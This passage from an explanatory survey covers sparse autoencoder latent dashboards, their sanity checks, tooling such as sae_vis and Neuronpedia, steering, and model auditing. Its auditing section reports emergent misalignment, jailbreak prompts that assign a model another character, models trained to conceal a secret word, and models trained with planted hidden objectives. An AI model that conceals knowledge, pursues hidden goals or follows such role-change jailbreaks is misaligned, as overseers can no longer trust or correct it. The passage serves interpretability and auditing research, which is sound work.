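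A more direct remedy is to include the later layers that process a latent's effect in the calculation, as *Query Lens* (ICML 2026) does. *Query Lens* gives coherent token lists for some latents that the ordinary logit lens can't explain, including one whose list changed from random symbols to words about food.

Another test, the output score, amplifies the latent and measures the effect on the model's output. Arad and colleagues used it to choose latents for steering, which means amplifying a latent to change what the model outputs. On the steering benchmark AxBench, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave results about three times as good as the SAE results first reported with the benchmark. Filtering accounts for only part of that gain, because Arad and colleagues' SAE results were already better before filtering. Filtering raised their score from 0.293 to 0.546 at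 layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

A latent close to the output isn't necessarily easy to steer with. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of latents in a 9-billion-parameter model that needed more than the strongest amplification tested ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36.

### Readable latents from random networks

Researchers have randomized part of the system to test whether a meaningless latent can have a convincing dashboard. If it can, a readable dashboard is weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

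In one such test, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer after shuffling the entries within each weight matrix, which preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys the structure they learned in training. Some of the SAE's latents fired on single tokens such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. Logit effects are also important evidence for the real model's latents. SAE training doesn't use these effects, so a match between them and the activating examples can't come only from patterns in the text.

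Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on deeper models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions were similar in the larger models, but the random version scored lower in the smallest model.

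In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each input token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the readable latents depend on each token having a consistent vector. A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, and an SAE can find that regularity even if the network has learned nothing.

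The latents from random models were also simpler. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero when all the activation falls on one token. In trained models, it rose from early layers to late ones, as expected if later latents respond to more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. A dashboard that shows a latent activating on one word in many unrelated contexts is therefore weak evidence of learning, even if the latent's label has an excellent score.

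Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
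- A frozen encoder keeps its random input directions, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

With one common type of SAE, labels for the soft-frozen version had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.5 for guessing. The two versions also scored similarly on a causal editing test, at 0.73 and 0.72. This test transfers latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Parisians.

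These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they first appear. The encoder determines which texts activate a latent, and the label describes those texts. Two of the three baselines train the encoder normally, so their latents can learn to respond to real patterns even if their decoder directions are poor. The frozen-encoder baseline is the harder test for labels, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

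A cosine of 0.8 also leaves a lot of room to learn. A direction that meets the limit exactly can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Almost any useful direction is therefore nearly perpendicular to r, and training can give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with it. The random part would add little to any one token's logit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent. That is correct, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly the right way.

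Further experiments in the same paper support this reading. As the required cosine rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681, and with a fully frozen decoder it was 0.562. The first drops are within the variation between training runs, but the drop for the fully frozen decoder is statistically significant. Across all the models and baselines tested for significance, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing.

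Even so, 0.562 is a high score for an SAE whose output directions are random. Causal editing selects a set of latents to transfer, so a good score doesn't show that any single latent has the role its dashboard suggests. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the metrics and state explicitly that they are not rejecting SAEs. They recommend the frozen versions as a minimum standard, arguing that clearly beating them is stronger evidence that an SAE has learned real features.

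## Software that builds dashboards, and what people use them for

Anthropic's 2023 interface covered only the company's own small models, so researchers with other SAEs needed their own software. In March 2024 Callum McDougall announced sae_vis, a Python library that takes a language model, an SAE and a set of texts and writes the dashboards to a web page. Google DeepMind's interpretability team soon adopted it, which saved them from writing their own version, and Neuronpedia used it to generate pages.

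*SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) describes two views. The feature-centric view starts from one latent and copies Anthropic's layout. The prompt-centric view starts from text the user types in. The user chooses a token and a metric, and the library ranks the latents by their score on that token. The metric matters because a latent can be very active on a token and still have little effect on the model's next prediction.

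Version 0.3.0 added support for SAEs trained on attention layers, which move information between tokens. The text that explains such a latent may be many words before the token on which it fires. Direct feature attribution (DFA) finds that text. If z_t is the attention layer's output at token t, and z_{t←s} is the part of it that came from token s, then

e_i · z_t = Σ_s e_i · z_{t←s}

where e_i is latent i's encoder direction, the row of W_e that determines when it fires. Each term on the right is one token's contribution, and the dashboard displays the largest. DFA takes the attention weights as given, so it shows where the information came from but not why the model attended to that token.

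The same version can compare latents with linear probes in OthelloGPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. A linear probe is a direction that researchers train to detect a known fact, such as which player holds a square. A program can compute the exact board state, so an interpretation of an Othello latent is much easier to check than one about ordinary text.

Hovering over a token now shows its position in the dataset and how much ablating the latent changes the probability of the correct token.

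McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis, though he still accepts contributions. He suggests SAELens, a larger set of tools for working with SAEs, which uses a fork (a separately developed copy) of sae_vis.

### Dashboards by the thousand

The fork, *SAEDashboard*, comes from Decode Research, which also supports Neuronpedia. It works with any SAE in SAELens and is mainly for making dashboards at scale.

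*SAEDashboard* processes latents in batches to limit memory use. The GPT-2 Small SAE that contains the "dashboards" latent has 24,576 latents, and Neuronpedia's sample for it has about 3.1 million tokens, so storing every activation would take about 77 billion numbers, or 155 gigabytes at two bytes each. With 64 latents per batch, as in *SAEDashboard*'s introductory example, the activations take up about 400 megabytes, and the whole SAE needs 384 batches. A separate setting limits how many tokens go through the language model at once.

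The example also rescales the SAE so that every decoder direction has length one, which has the same effect as Templeton and colleagues' definition of activation.

The library also includes the Neuronpedia runner, which produces data in the format the website uses. It requires a Neuronpedia account, and the documentation describes it as for internal use only.

The runner also supports cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT has latents at every layer. Each latent reads from its own layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so it has several decoder directions instead of one. The user chooses a layer, and the dashboards cover only that layer's latents.

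### A Neuronpedia page in 2026

For example, Neuronpedia's current page for a latent at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B includes a label (terms related to "density"), the labelling method, and the model that wrote the label, GPT-4o mini. The six tokens the latent promotes most are forms of "density" and "densities", with logit weights of up to 1.47. Further down the list are ρ, the usual symbol for density in physics, as well as "denso" and the Chinese word for density. The latent is active on 0.216% of tokens, or about 10,000 of the 4.7 million in the sample.

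A configuration panel shows the dataset and the SAE's architecture. Another panel lists the latents whose directions are most similar to this one's, which can help readers find latents that cover cases this one misses. Readers can also comment on the latent, add it to a list or embed its dashboard in another page.

Knowing which model wrote a label is useful because different models can label the same latent differently. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method gives a model 24 tokens around each maximum activation, the token with that activation, and the ten most promoted tokens. For the same Gemma latent, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced the label "con" and GPT-4.1 nano produced "science/tech". The example displayed beside both labels is about a study population "non-consecutively included", so the first label seems to describe the word fragment and the second the subject of the text. OpenAI's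 o3 labelled a GPT-2 latent "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions", which includes part of its working. That label is apparently based on the promoted tokens, so those tokens aren't independent evidence for it.

Neuronpedia offers several ways to find a latent. Label search finds latents whose descriptions are close in meaning to a query, but mistakes in the labels affect its results. Search by inference doesn't rely on labels. It runs the user's text through the model and ranks latents by their activations, either on the whole text or on selected tokens. A newer search shows the top latents for each token and can hide those above a chosen density, because latents that fire on almost everything can crowd out the informative ones.

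Users can also test a latent on their own text or amplify it to steer the model, either on the site or from a program through the site's API. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes how Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, used the API to check a latent that seemed to fire on words beginning with "z". He tested it on 427 such words from a Scrabble list, and it fired on all of them.

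This tests sensitivity directly, which is relevant because feature absorption often leaves gaps in latents for first letters. The SAE was a Matryoshka SAE, whose training also requires smaller subsets of its latents to reconstruct the model's activations, partly to reduce absorption. The test doesn't measure specificity, since a latent that fired on every word would also have passed.

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons. It included a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers, and released the site's code on 31 March 2025. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own SAEs and import the public data.

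At the time of that release, Lin counted 11 models, more than 60 million latents and other concepts, and more than 50 million explanations, in over four terabytes of data. The Neuronpedia home page now lists 40 models and more than five terabytes. SAE dashboards have also become a smaller part of the site, as Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists nine kinds of tool, including one for browsing attention heads and another that translates a model's activations into plain English.

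### Learning to build the panels

Many newcomers learn the dashboard format by building one themselves. In an exercise set from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, students load a trained SAE, explore Neuronpedia and then write the code for each component of a dashboard. They then look for latents involved in a known task, such as completing "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the story. Later exercises cover connections between latents and SAE training.

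The ARENA set was numbered 1.3.2 in October 2024, but a third-party study guide from 2026, arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, lists it as 1.3.3, "Interpretability with SAEs". The guide treats inspecting latents and building dashboards as core work, and training an SAE as optional. It asks students to find one latent that looks semantic, one that looks syntactic and one they can't explain. It also says that ARENA insists on "latent" for a direction the SAE learned and "feature" for a property of the data, so that students don't assume every latent matches a real property.

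### Steering and circuits

In 2024 a Google DeepMind team used latents to improve a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. An earlier vector for GPT-2 XL was the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". The team ran an SAE with 131,072 latents on "Anger" and found that the most active latent accounted for 16% of the total activation on the final token. Its activating examples and promoted tokens were clearly about anger.

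Adding only that latent's direction produced angry text more often than adding the original vector, for the same reduction in the model's general performance. The dashboard identified the latent, and the steering experiment confirmed that it had the expected effect.

The team had less success with a vector that made the model talk about weddings. Almost all of the most active latents were interpretable, but a vector built only from the interpretable ones was much worse than the original. Subtracting a few latents from the contrasting prompt, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", improved the result drastically. Those latents seemed to represent the word "constantly", and the team couldn't explain why this helped. A clear dashboard is therefore a poor way to decide which latents matter for a behaviour. The team did get a small improvement by removing latents that were interpretable but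 irrelevant, such as two that represented the spaces used as padding.

Researchers also use dashboards to interpret circuits, the chains of internal steps that lead to a particular output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs, which partly reveal these steps, and an interface on Neuronpedia for exploring the graphs. Their nodes include latents from transcoders. A connection between two latents means little until researchers work out what each one responds to, so misreading one dashboard can lead them to misinterpret a whole path.

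These dashboards may also be based on less text. Neuronpedia's page for a CLT latent in Gemma 2 2B uses 16,384 prompts, less than half the number used for the "density" latent in the same model.

### Auditing models

Auditors use latents to look for behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend or that the model conceals. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) traces this partly to one latent in GPT-4o.

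The researchers found that latent #10 was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. They then read the texts that activated it most. In the model's pretraining data, these were quotes from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, they were prompts that told the model to play a different character. The researchers also read the model's output with the latent amplified, and they named the latent "toxic persona". This is stronger evidence than a typical dashboard offers, because it combines two very different datasets with a causal test. They also selected the latent by its effect, so an appealing label couldn't have influenced the choice.

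*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a later study, relies more heavily on labels. For each kind of training data, it ranks latents by how much their average activation changes and keeps the 200 largest increases and 200 largest decreases. The researchers took labels from Neuronpedia, or had GPT-5-mini write them where none existed. They then chose latents by hand, favouring those with labels about jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or sarcasm, as well as suppressed latents related to refusal or empathy. Selecting by label makes a long list manageable, but it could easily leave out an important latent whose label is vague or wrong.

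Other audits give the information to a second language model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an auditor model tries to guess something that another model has learned to hide, such as a secret word. It receives either the labels of selected latents or the tokens closest to their directions. The researchers select latents by multiplying each one's average activation on the relevant text by a term that penalises high density. Search engines use a similar method to find words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere.

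*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies the idea to models that avoid topics that are politically sensitive in China. If the dashboard's dataset contains articles about a censored event, its activating examples could reveal the facts to the auditor even if the model doesn't know them. The researchers therefore wrote labels from 10 million tokens of text after filtering out passages with sensitive keywords. One latent that fired on a question about Falun Gong protests outside China corresponded to distributing leaflets, a relevant clue that can't simply have come from an article about Falun Gong in the examples.

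An auditor normally has to interpret a new SAE for each new model. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) try to avoid this by training one large dictionary on several models together. Each latent has a record with its top examples, an automated label and a list of the models that use it. When a new model arrives, they keep the latents fixed and learn only how to reconstruct the new model's activations from them. They then train a second SAE on whatever the shared latents fail to reconstruct, which should include anything peculiar to the new model.

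To test this, Wu and Che trained versions of Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The second SAE's top-ranked latent matched the planted objective in all six runs that tested recovery. Intervening on the planted mechanism reduced the behaviour to zero, with no change on matched controls. An ordinary SAE and a method that compares two models both failed to recover the objectives in Mistral.

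The result mainly supports the ranking, because the experiment didn't measure whether an auditor could recognise an unknown objective from the latent's record. A planted objective is also probably easier to isolate than one that develops during normal training. Wu and Che treat automated labels only as hypotheses to check with new examples, altered prompts and interventions.

### Displays that start somewhere else

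A standard dashboard is most useful to someone who already has a latent to inspect. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) helps users who have a concept and want to find a latent for it. It suggests a better query, shows which layers have the most matching labels, and places the latents on a map. The user can then test a latent on new text and steer the model with it.

The tool's most useful addition is a chart that plots each sample text by how strongly it activates the latent and how closely its meaning matches the label. If the label is good, the points lie near the diagonal. High activation with low similarity suggests that the latent responds to something the label omits, while low activation with high similarity suggests that the label is too broad. In one test, a latent labelled as references to plants activated strongly on a text with little similarity to its label. The text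 used "plant" to mean a factory, so the latent was responding at least partly to the word itself.

Li and colleagues tested the tool with 12 computer science students, all of whom had some understanding of SAEs. The students' average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. The study did not report how accurately they interpreted latents and had no comparison group using an ordinary dashboard, so it does not show that the tool helped them avoid mistakes.

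*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how latents relate to each other. Researchers often use the UMAP algorithm to flatten thousands of dimensions into a two-dimensional map, but this can separate similar latents and put unrelated ones together. In one case, two latents about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the map.

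Yan and colleagues add a network view. Each node is a small group of nearby latents, and a line joins two groups that share a member. One group contains latents for sugar, honey and bees, which links food to animals. The tool finds latents for a concept by comparing the concept with the latents' automated labels, so it may miss a mislabelled latent. Yan and colleagues name label quality as a key limitation.

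For a model that sorts text into categories, a latent's relationship to the model's decisions is more relevant than the tokens it promotes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for such models. The example model classifies news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology. For each latent, the tool takes the articles that activate it and tabulates the model's predicted categories against the correct ones (a confusion matrix). Users can rank latents by a particular mistake, such as classifying a technology article as business, and test a latent on their own text.

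This ranking can reveal a group of articles that the model handles badly, but it doesn't show that the latent causes the errors. For example, a latent might fire on stories about technology companies, which are hard to classify whether or not the model uses that latent.

Five PhD students tried SAEfarer for half an hour each and generally liked it. They commonly complained that the example snippets were too short. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the dataset's category was wrong. A snippet copied into the test box could produce different activations, because the original values depended on words outside the snippet. Most of the students wanted to see every latent active on a given text, as in Anthropic's per-text interface and the prompt-centric view of sae_vis.
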